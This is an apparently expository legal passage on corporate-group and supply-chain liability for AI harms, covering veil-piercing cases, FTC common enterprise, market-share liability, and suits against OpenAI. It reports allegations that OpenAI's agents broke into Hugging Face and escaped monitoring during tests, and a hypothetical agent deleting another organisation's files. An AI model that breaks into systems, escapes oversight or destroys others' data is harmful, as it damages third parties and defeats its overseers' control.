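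DHN ran a cash-and-carry grocery from a warehouse in east London. One subsidiary, Bronze, owned the building, and another owned the vehicles. DHN had agreed to buy the building from Bronze, but it bought Bronze's shares instead to avoid a second payment of stamp duty, a tax on the transfer. In 1970 the local council compulsorily purchased the site for housing, and the business closed. The council paid for the land but refused to compensate anyone for the loss of the business, because Bronze, the landowner, had no business of its own and DHN did not own the land.

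The Court of Appeal sided with the group in *DHN Food Distributors v Tower Hamlets* (1976). Lord Denning described the group as virtually a partnership of three companies. He thought a technicality should not deprive it of compensation, especially as DHN could have transferred the land to itself at any time before the purchase. Lord Justice Goff was more cautious. He relied on DHN owning both subsidiaries outright and neither having separate operations, and he declined to say that courts could treat every group as one business. He also had two property-law grounds for reaching the same result, so his decision did not depend on the one-business argument.

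Two years later, in *Woolfson v Strathclyde Regional Council* (1978), the House of Lords heard a similar claim about a bridal shop in Glasgow. Solomon Woolfson held 999 of the 1,000 shares in the company that ran the shop. He owned part of the premises himself, and another company, in which he held two-thirds of the shares, owned the rest. The judges refused to treat Woolfson and the two companies as one business. Lord Keith distinguished *DHN* because the company that ran the shop had no control over the owners of the premises. He also doubted that *DHN* was right, because he thought a court should pierce the veil only if the company is a "mere façade concealing the true facts". After *Adams v Cape* also rejected the one-business argument for the asbestos workers, *DHN* had little force beyond its own facts.

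Even at its height, *DHN* was a weak precedent for the hospital, because nobody in that case wanted one company to pay another's debts. Lord Denning ignored the boundaries between companies to give a group more money, while the hospital would be asking a court to ignore them to take money from a group. *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups* (2024) finds that company law treats these boundaries differently depending on whether shareholders' rights are at stake or creditors want the shareholders to pay.

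### Regulators have a broader test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. If several companies form a "common enterprise", the FTC can hold each liable for what the others did. Judges consider whether the companies have the same people in control, share offices and staff, mix their money and advertise together. They also consider whether the owners do business through a maze of interrelated companies, as *Delaware Watch v. FTC*, a 1964 decision about watch sellers, put it.

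*FTC v. Network Services Depot* (2010) concerned internet kiosks marketed as investments. The federal appeals court for the western states said the FTC could prove a common enterprise by showing either that the companies' economic interests were strongly interdependent or that they pooled assets and revenues. The defendants had the same owners and managers, pooled their resources, staff and funds, and all played some part in selling the kiosks.

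Texas and South Carolina also require proof that the owners abused the corporate form, but the FTC does not have to prove this. The FTC also uses the common-enterprise theory in cases that don't involve outright fraud. In 2014, a federal judge in New Jersey let it pursue common-enterprise allegations against several companies in the Wyndham hotel group after hackers stole guests' payment card details.

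The entrepreneur's three companies could easily fit this test, but the hospital could not use it because the FTC Act doesn't let private parties sue. The FTC's own power to recover money is also narrower since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), when the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not get refunds for consumers under the provision it had mainly used, though other provisions remain. Some reformers want to extend common-enterprise liability to AI companies.

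The competition rules in the European Union's treaties prohibit anti-competitive agreements between "undertakings". The EU's Court of Justice defines an undertaking as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, so one undertaking can consist of several companies.

*Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009) concerned a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive. The European Commission had fined the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel and four of its subsidiaries €20.99 million, with joint and several liability. Akzo Nobel objected that the Commission had relied on little more than its ownership of the subsidiaries. The court held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume from that alone that the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary's market conduct. The parent must then pay unless it proves that the subsidiary acted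 independently, which parents seldom manage. Under this rule, Kodak would have had to produce the evidence instead of the injured keyboard users.

The cap on fines helps explain why the Commission wants to reach the whole group. The Commission can fine an undertaking up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. If a subsidiary with sales of €5 million counted alone, the maximum would be €500,000, however much the cartel had earned its owners. If the subsidiary belongs to an undertaking with sales of €10 billion, the maximum is €1 billion.

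Private victims can also use the concept, and a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's conduct as well as the reverse. Sumal, a Spanish company, bought two trucks in the late 1990s from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler, the German manufacturer, which was then part of a truck cartel. Sumal claimed about €22,000 in damages from the subsidiary. In *Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021), the Court of Justice allowed such claims if the parent and subsidiary belong to the same undertaking. The subsidiary's business must also have a specific link to the cartel, such as selling the product it covered, so a conglomerate's food subsidiary would not have to pay for a cartel in trucks.

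Under this approach, if a parent company owned all of the operator, the hospital would hardly need to argue about shared offices or mixed bank accounts. But the approach belongs to competition law, and a hospital that lost its files because someone was careless has no competition claim. Ordinary injury law in European countries does not automatically treat a parent and its subsidiary as one business.

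### When nobody knows whose product it was

Industry-wide liability can join competing companies that have no common owner. Between 1955 and 1959, blasting caps, the small detonators that set off dynamite, injured thirteen children in ten American states. The children's lawyers could not identify which company had made which cap, so they sued six manufacturers and their trade association, which together made up almost the entire American industry. They mainly complained that the caps carried no warning. According to figures the lawyers submitted, the manufacturers knew of between 86 and 137 such accidents in each of those years. The lawyers also alleged that the companies had considered warning labels together, rejected them and lobbied against laws that would have required them.

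In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), Judge Weinstein refused to dismiss claims against manufacturers of blasting caps that had injured children. The companies had followed the same safety practice and delegated some safety work to their trade association, so a court could find that they had jointly controlled the risk. The children still had to show that one of the defendants had probably made the caps, because Canadian factories might have supplied them. If they did, each defendant would have to prove that it had not made a particular cap. Weinstein thought this fair for an industry of five or ten producers but possibly quite unfair for one with countless small producers. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent because it decided only that the children might have a case, and it assumed a single national tort law, although tort law varies by state.

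The number of producers became important in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent a miscarriage. Roughly 200 companies had sold the drug, and she sued five whose DES had an identical formula. The California Supreme Court held, four to three, that *Hall* did not apply because there were far too many manufacturers and Sindell had not shown that they delegated safety to a trade association.

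The majority created market-share liability instead. The claimant must sue manufacturers that together sold a substantial share of the drug her mother might have taken. Each manufacturer pays a fraction of the damages equal to its share of that market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

Suppose the damages are $1 million. Company A sold 40% of the drug, B sold 30% and C sold 20%, and the companies that sold the remaining 10% have disappeared. A pays $400,000, B pays $300,000 and C pays $200,000. The claimant never receives the last $100,000, because the court later held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each company owes only its own share. She also cannot sue just one small seller, because the court held in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that 10% of national sales was not a substantial share.

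Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that claimants could now win substantial damages without proving that any defendant had probably caused their injuries. He argued that moving the burden of proof to the defendants was unfair because they were no more able than the plaintiff to identify who made the pills. This is a fair criticism of the result in a single case, but the defence of market-share liability depends on adding many cases together. If a thousand daughters each have a $1 million claim, A, which sold 40% of the pills, pays $400 million in total, and its pills probably did about that much damage.

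That defence works only if one company's pills are as dangerous as another's. Suppose A sold 40% of a drug and B sold 60%, but A's version was a tenth as harmful. A would have caused about 6% of the injuries but would pay 40% of the damages. Ohio's Supreme Court refused to apply market-share liability to asbestos in *Goldman v. Johns-Manville* (1987), partly because asbestos products vary so much in how dangerous they are. Some courts require less similarity between products. In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a boy poisoned by lead paint sue pigment makers under a related theory, although the makers argued that their pigments differed.

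*Beyond Enterprise Liability in DES Cases*, a law review note on *Sindell*, uses "enterprise liability" to mean industry-wide liability. In a modern AI proposal, the phrase could refer to companies under one owner or to competitors, so readers should check which is meant.

### What an API contract leaves out

Courts in these cases looked for common control, pooled operations or money, or interchangeable products. An ordinary contract for access to a model through an API involves none of these. The host and its customer have different owners, managers and accounts, and money passes between them only when the customer pays its bill. The host may set rules of use, but it does not choose the customer's staff or decide which files an agent may delete. The two companies depend on each other, but that does not make them one business.

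The products differ too, so each company's sales don't measure how much it contributed to the lost files. Models from rival developers are not interchangeable, because they fail in different ways and at different rates. The closest match to DES would be ten hosts serving the same open-weight model, if the hospital could not discover which of them had run the 40 instances. All ten would then share any defect in the weights, but the defect would trace back to one known developer. If the hospital complained instead that the host had ignored warning signs in its logs, the hosts would no longer be interchangeable, because one might have monitored its traffic carefully and another not at all.

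*Hall* might help a victim who could not tell whose model had caused the harm, if a handful of developers had adopted the same inadequate safeguard through an industry body. The victim would not have to identify the model but would still have to prove that the safeguard was inadequate.

Some AI partnerships are much closer than a standard API contract. A host might take a share of the deployer's revenue instead of a fee per request, lend the deployer engineers and sell the product under a joint brand. The FTC could then argue that the two companies have strongly interdependent economic interests. The hospital, suing on its own behalf in a state that follows Texas, would still need evidence of abuse.

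## Can a claim reach the whole of an AI company's corporate group?

Two American states have sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Their court filings show how a claimant might sue an AI group made up of several companies, though neither state has yet proved its allegations.

### Five companies and a chief executive

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued over ChatGPT, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot had encouraged suicides and helped people plan murders. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and five Delaware companies with head offices in San Francisco. California sued two of the same companies in November.

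| Company | Its function, according to Florida | Does California sue it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent. Governs the group, sets its safety mission and publishes the rules for how its models should behave | Yes |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company. Builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT | Yes |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core intellectual property | Not by name |
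| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo | Not by name |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Handles operational development and sales, and manages ChatGPT subscriptions | Not by name |

Florida gives most of these descriptions to show that its courts have jurisdiction over companies based elsewhere. On the separate question of whether each company did anything wrong, it mostly treats the group as a unit, alleging that the defendants "collectively" own, design, test, market and distribute ChatGPT.

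Florida's case is much weaker against some of the companies than others. If the Foundation wrote the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, as Florida alleges, it could be at fault for writing them carelessly. OpenAI Global seems to be a defendant mainly because it owns OpCo and benefits from its business, which is true of any parent company. Florida argues that OpenAI Holdings is liable because it owns the technology and profits from it, but owning a model is not careless in itself. The state would have a stronger case against Holdings if it had evidence that someone there made a decision, such as licensing a model they knew was unsafe.

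Florida brings ten claims. Four are under its consumer protection statute, and the others are for negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida does not ask the court to pierce the corporate veil in any of them.

The consumer claims might let Florida treat the companies as one business anyway. The state's statute requires courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of the FTC Act, so Uthmeier could argue that the OpenAI companies form a common enterprise, without showing that anyone abused the corporate form. The hospital with the deleted files could probably not use this argument, because the statute excludes claims for injury, death and damage to property other than what the consumer bought.

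### How OpenAI has responded

In a public response quoted in Rewind 94.3's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, OpenAI said that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes and that it keeps strengthening its safeguards. It also moved the case to federal court, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding who is liable. According to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge held that relying on a breach of federal law was not enough to give the federal court jurisdiction over state consumer claims.

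Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the lawsuit as still under deliberation.

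In private lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It has also relied on the constitutional right to free speech, a defence that a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. These arguments would protect every company in the group equally. If ChatGPT is not a product, for instance, strict product liability claims fail against all of them, and nobody has to decide which one made it.

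### Would the veil hold?

A claimant who wanted to pierce the veil would probably face Delaware's demanding test. Florida alleges plenty of control, with the Foundation overseeing the for-profit companies and Altman running both sides. But Kodak also had considerable control over Atex, and Kodak won without a trial. Florida also alleges plenty of deception about how safe ChatGPT is, but piercing would require showing that the owners misused the companies themselves, for example by draining one of them to avoid its debts.

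The Foundation's minority stake is another difficulty. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the Group by appointing its board, but a court that requires unity of ownership may hesitate to extend liability to a parent with about a quarter of the shares.

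A claimant's best argument may be that one company owns the technology while another, OpCo, deals with the customers. The court in *Sea-Land* cited a similar split between assets and liabilities as an example of the injustice needed to pierce the corporate veil. But many ordinary groups keep their intellectual property in a separate company for tax or licensing reasons, so the claimant would have to show that the split was a scheme to leave OpCo unable to pay.

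That would be hard to show at present for a loss the size of the hospital's. Florida puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion. This is investors' estimate of what the whole group is worth, not the cash OpCo holds, but a company that manages ChatGPT's subscriptions can presumably pay $30 million. If the hospital won that sum from OpCo and OpCo paid, a second judgment against Holdings would add nothing, because the hospital cannot collect twice for the same loss.

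If a thousand hospitals each lost $30 million, their claims would total $30 billion. That might exhaust OpCo's assets while the group's most valuable property sat in Holdings, so piercing the corporate veil would become important. A single large claim could exhaust a smaller developer's operating company in the same way.

### Suing the parent for its own safety decisions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later.

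One of Bonta's theories is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet by testing models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

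The other theory uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading, unlawful and unfair business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring, but left out or removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's spokesperson that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

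California has an easier task than the hospital in one respect, because OpenAI trained these models, ran them and started the agents, so it can't blame a fine-tuner or outside operator. Bonta still has to establish what the Foundation and OpenAI Group each did, since the opening of the complaint refers to them together as "OpenAI".

The Foundation is more exposed to a claim than most parents. Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of the Foundation could require precautions and halt the release of a model. Bonta helped secure that power, and his lawsuit may now put it under scrutiny. If the committee reviewed the tests and approved them, a claimant could argue that the Foundation itself was careless, much as David Chandler argued about Cape's handling of asbestos. The claim is weaker if the committee never heard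 about the tests, because the models were experimental and nobody was releasing them. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent is not directly liable merely because it has the power to control a subsidiary.

The claimant needs to know who approved what, but the group holds the records. California, for example, accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

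Investigators can address their questions to the whole group. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defines "OpenAI" as six named entities plus all their parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and employees. The named entities do not include OpenAI Group, which is presumably covered as an affiliate. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, from a private suit in Florida, names OpenAI Group and another company, OAI International. A broad definition can save an investigator from working out the group's structure first, but it does not make any of those companies liable.

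Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because it thought the state was stretching the doctrine to cover the sale of a lawful product. That objection is weaker against Bonta's claim, which is about dangerous experiments, than against Florida's claim about ChatGPT.

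The hospital would receive no money even if California won completely, because abatement means removing the danger and civil penalties go to public bodies. The hospital would need its own negligence claim, although a finding that the Foundation had approved careless tests might help other victims of those tests.

### Altman's personal liability

A company's officers can be liable for its wrongs if they personally took part in them, but not just because they run the company. A claimant does not have to pierce the corporate veil to sue officers who took part. A Florida appeals court applied this principle to the state's consumer protection statute in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008).

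Florida alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. Its most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The state says OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat a Google release by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them personally.

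If Florida can prove this, it will have shown that a particular person made the decision and ignored a warning. It would still have to connect the missing tests to particular injuries. The complaint identifies several people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, but the Florida State University gunman is not among them. Florida also recounts complaints about Altman's honesty at earlier companies, which might affect whether a jury believes him but are poor evidence that he made ChatGPT dangerous.

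Altman is a defendant to all ten claims except fraudulent misrepresentation. A judgment against him might not cost him much, because Delaware law often allows a company to reimburse officers who acted in good faith, and many companies also insure them. This may help victims, since few executives could pay $30 million from savings, but it weakens the argument that personal liability will make executives more careful.

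### When the group changes shape

A corporate group may have changed by the time a victim sues. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, bought the social network X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Suppose Grok had wiped the hospital's files in 2025. If xAI remained a separate subsidiary, the hospital would still have its claim against xAI, but would not gain one against SpaceX merely because SpaceX had bought xAI.

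The purchase could still change the hospital's chances of being paid. SpaceX might fund a subsidiary that would otherwise have run out of money, or it might move xAI's computers and models elsewhere in the group. If xAI did not receive a fair price for them, the hospital would have a better argument for piercing the veil, and insolvency law might let creditors undo the transfer. If the harm occurred after the purchase, the hospital could also ask whether SpaceX's own managers had begun making safety decisions about Grok.

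The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, caps fines for breaking its main rules at 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine therefore depends on who counts as the provider. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was considering whether any fine against X should take into account revenue from Musk's other companies, including SpaceX.

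In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. It said it based the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches. A €120 million fine is within the limit for any provider with a turnover of at least €2 billion, so we cannot tell from the amount how much of Musk's business the Commission needed to count. Whether a larger fine is within the limit could depend on how much of the business is counted. If the provider's turnover were €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

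### Hiring the people and licensing the model

A large company can also get most of what it wants from an AI start-up without buying it. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology and hired its two founders and some of its researchers. Character.AI remained a separate company and kept its users and any liability to them. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection earlier that year.

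Veil-piercing is of little use against a licensee like Google, because the licensee does not become the start-up's parent. The closest doctrine is successor liability, which sometimes makes the buyer of a business liable for the seller's debts. American courts usually apply it only if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the deal was in effect a merger, the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or the parties were fraudulently escaping liability. In a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up still exists and has different owners from the licensee, so a court may well find that none of these conditions is met.

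California goes further for defective products. Under *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a company that buys a manufacturing business and continues the same product line can be liable for defects in products the old company sold. But Google did not take over Character.AI's chatbot service, so it would have a good defense to that claim too.

What happens to the fee matters more to a victim. If the reported $2.7 billion stayed in the start-up, it would cover the hospital's loss 90 times over. In Character.AI's case, much of the money reportedly went to buying out shareholders. Creditors can sometimes recover payments to shareholders that left the company insolvent, but someone injured two years later may struggle to show that the company could have foreseen the claim when it paid them.

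A victim may do better to sue the richer company for its own conduct. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued both the start-up and Google after her son's death, alleging that Google had itself contributed to the chatbot. Such a claim depends on what Google did before the harm, so a licence signed afterward would not be enough.

### Who counts as the developer?

Legislators can settle some of these arguments in advance by deciding which companies a law covers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier developers", those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer,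 is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party.

The affiliate rule stops a corporate group from avoiding the law by putting training and revenue in separate companies. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns nothing, while its sister company sells access to the model and earns $600 million. The training subsidiary is still a large frontier developer, and nobody has to prove that the group arranged its companies for that purpose.

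The weakness of SB 53 is its computing threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if even one of its models exceeds the threshold, but some duties, such as publishing a report when releasing a frontier model, do not apply to models below it. A group that kept all its models under the threshold would be outside the law, even if it earned $50 billion a year and its models were among the best in the world.

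SB 53 doesn't give the hospital a right to compensation either. Only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The law may still help a victim gather evidence, because a large developer's published framework must explain how the company ensures its staff follow its safety procedures. If the framework gives a committee of the parent company the final decision, the hospital's lawyers will know to ask for that committee's records.

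## Who answers along the chain from developer to agent operator?

If no common owner connects the four companies in the hospital's case, its lawyers have to build a separate claim against each one. Most American states have similar rules for a company whose product ends up inside someone else's. (European legislators have written their own rules for the same chain.)

### Strict liability along a chain of sale

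Strict liability appeals to victims because it can apply to several companies at once. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the brakes of a nearly new car failed, injuring the driver and his sister. Ford pointed out that the car had passed through its dealers' hands, and the dealer that sold it had not built it. The California Supreme Court ruled that Ford and the dealer could both be strictly liable. It added that the maker of a finished product cannot avoid liability by tracing the defect to a part that another company supplied. Many states have since protected shops that only resell a product, though often not when the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

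This rule can help the hospital only if a court accepts that software is a product. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, denied this in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide, arguing that strict liability covers only tangible goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claim in May 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that she relied on alleged defects in the app's design that made the harmful conversations possible. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can proceed.

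The host would also say that it sells a service, because its customers pay per use and never receive a copy of the model. Strict liability covers injury to people and damage to property, but courts disagree about whether data is property. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a company can be liable for wrongfully taking someone's electronic records, just as it can for taking paper ones. A federal appeals court interpreting an insurance policy held in *America Online v. St. Paul* (2003) that data is not tangible property.

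Even under strict liability, a claimant who challenges a design has to prove something close to carelessness in most states, namely that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. For the hospital, the alternative might be an agent that asks a person before deleting anything. The claimant's burden is lighter in California. Once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

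### The developer as a parts supplier

A developer that sells access to its model resembles a company that makes engines for other firms' machines. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, set out a rule for suppliers of component parts. A supplier is liable if the part was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in building the part into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

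This protected DuPont when patients sued it over failed jaw implants. The manufacturer, Vitek, had made the implants with Teflon bought from DuPont, and it went bankrupt after they broke down inside patients' jaws. In the *TMJ Implants* litigation (1996), a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. The result was harsh on the patients, but the opposite rule would have required DuPont to understand everything its customers made. Some suppliers had already stopped selling to implant makers for fear of lawsuits, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect such suppliers.

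Garcia argued that Google was a parts supplier that had become much more involved. Google replied that the app contained none of its proprietary parts and that it had not substantially participated in putting one there. The judge let the claim proceed on Garcia's allegations. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes these from the judge's order. Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had helped to integrate its models into the app. Google also provided cloud computing services. After the ruling, a Google spokesman told Claims Journal that Google and Character AI were entirely separate and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app (*Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025).

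The ruling probably threatens few ordinary developers, although Garcia's lawyer called it historic, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Thousands of businesses can connect to a model through an API without the developer's engineers seeing what they build. A developer whose staff spend months in a large customer's office, adjusting the model to its product, is closer to the position Garcia said Google was in. The component-parts rule therefore has the same drawback as the rules for parent companies, because a supplier can reduce its risk of liability by offering less help with safety.

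The case settled, so no jury decided what Google had contributed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. A family with a new claim would therefore have even more reason to pursue Google.

In the hospital example, the developer did not help build the deletion service, so the hospital would have to show that the model itself was defective. A model that sometimes ignored clear instructions to stay out of other organisations' systems would be faulty in almost any product. But if the model deleted every old file it could find because the operator had carelessly told it to, it would look more like a sound part in a badly designed service. The useful evidence would be the developer's test results and other customers' complaints about the same behaviour.

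The hospital could also allege a failure to warn. A supplier must warn of dangers that it knows about or should know about. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier may rely on its buyer to pass a warning on to the final user if the supplier warned the buyer adequately or knew that the buyer already understood the danger, and if relying on that buyer was reasonable. A developer would point to the safety report it published with the model, and the hospital's lawyers would compare that report with the developer's internal records. A statement that the model "may take unintended actions" is a poor warning if the developer knew that the model deleted the wrong files once in every hundred tasks.

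Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the component-parts rule fits agents badly. A carmaker installs the engine before the car leaves the factory, whereas an agent may choose other companies' agents as it works. The first agent's developer never specified those parts, so a court would have to decide whether that developer had assembled a product at all. But letting an agent use any other agent it can find is a design choice, and a court could ask whether the company that made that choice should have limited the agent to those the company had tested.

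### The fine-tuner and substantial modification

The developer will also say that the fine-tuner changed the model. Two New York cases about machines show what this defence can achieve.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine because the gate got in the way. A 17-year-old employee put his hand through the hole and was badly injured. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the design after someone else had substantially altered the machine, despite evidence that the maker should have known the gate made this customer's work impossible. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery worker, also 17, lost his hand in a meat grinder after the shop had removed the guard. A warning costs much less than a guard that nobody can remove, and the same court held that the maker could still be liable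 for failing to warn people about using the grinder without a guard.

Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards is much like cutting the hole in the gate. Under New York law, an open-weight developer would have a good defence to a claim about the model's design but might still have a duty to warn about what fine-tuning can do. Many other states excuse the maker only if it could not have foreseen the change. That will be hard to argue for a developer that publishes its weights so that others can adapt them, particularly since people have already removed the safeguards from thousands of models.

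The fine-tuner has less protection. It made a new version and supplied it to others, so the hospital can sue it for careless training or testing. In a state that treats the model as a product, the hospital can also sue it as the maker of a defective product. The fine-tuner's best defense is that the original model already behaved this way.

The hospital could test that answer by giving both versions the same task many times. Suppose the adapted model deletes files it should not touch in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the original does so in 10. The adaptation then accounts for about 40 of the 50 wrongful deletions, or 80%. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so 80% would be strong evidence against the fine-tuner. If the original did it in 30 runs, the adaptation would account for only 40%, and the hospital would do better to concentrate on the developer. American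 judges have used similar reasoning about drugs that may have caused a disease. The hospital would need copies of both versions and the operator's instructions and settings, but a company that expects a lawsuit may already have retired the version it served that night.

### The API host and the Section 230 dispute

American law does not usually require a business to stop its customers from harming strangers, so the hospital's best claim against the host is that the host received a specific warning and did nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists steps that an AI provider may need to take after an incident, including revoking access, isolating the computers that serve the model, returning to an earlier safe version and restricting what agents can do. The list can help the hospital name a precaution that was available to the host. The hospital also needs evidence of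 when the host was warned. Few juries would call the host careless if the first complaint arrived five minutes before the last file disappeared, but more might if it arrived three days before.

The hospital could also accuse the host of aiding someone else's wrong. In *Garcia*, the judge let such a claim against Google continue. But the hospital would have to show that the host knew of the wrong, and *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) set a demanding standard. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for letting the group's supporters use their services. The US Supreme Court ruled for the companies, which had offered those supporters the same services as everyone else.

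A host may also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Whether Section 230 protects an AI host is disputed.

The host would argue that the output is someone else's information, because the customer wrote the request, another company trained the model, and the host merely ran the computers. The hospital would answer that the text did not exist until the host's computers generated it. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it and has no immunity for it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website had helped to create discriminatory content by requiring users to answer discriminatory questions. During argument in *Gonzalez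 v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the immunity, but his remark is not binding.

Another argument avoids the question of who created the output. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast users were travelling, after a crash killed their sons. The court allowed the claim because it concerned the product's design, not anything Snap had published. The hospital's complaint is that the host kept serving an agent that was destroying records, which seems further from publishing than a chatbot's false statement about somebody. But the host could reply that blocking a customer's output is the same as a publisher rejecting material, and courts have often applied Section 230 to such decisions.

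### The deployer, its chatbot and its vendor

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement discounts. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow discounts after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had carelessly misled the customer. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

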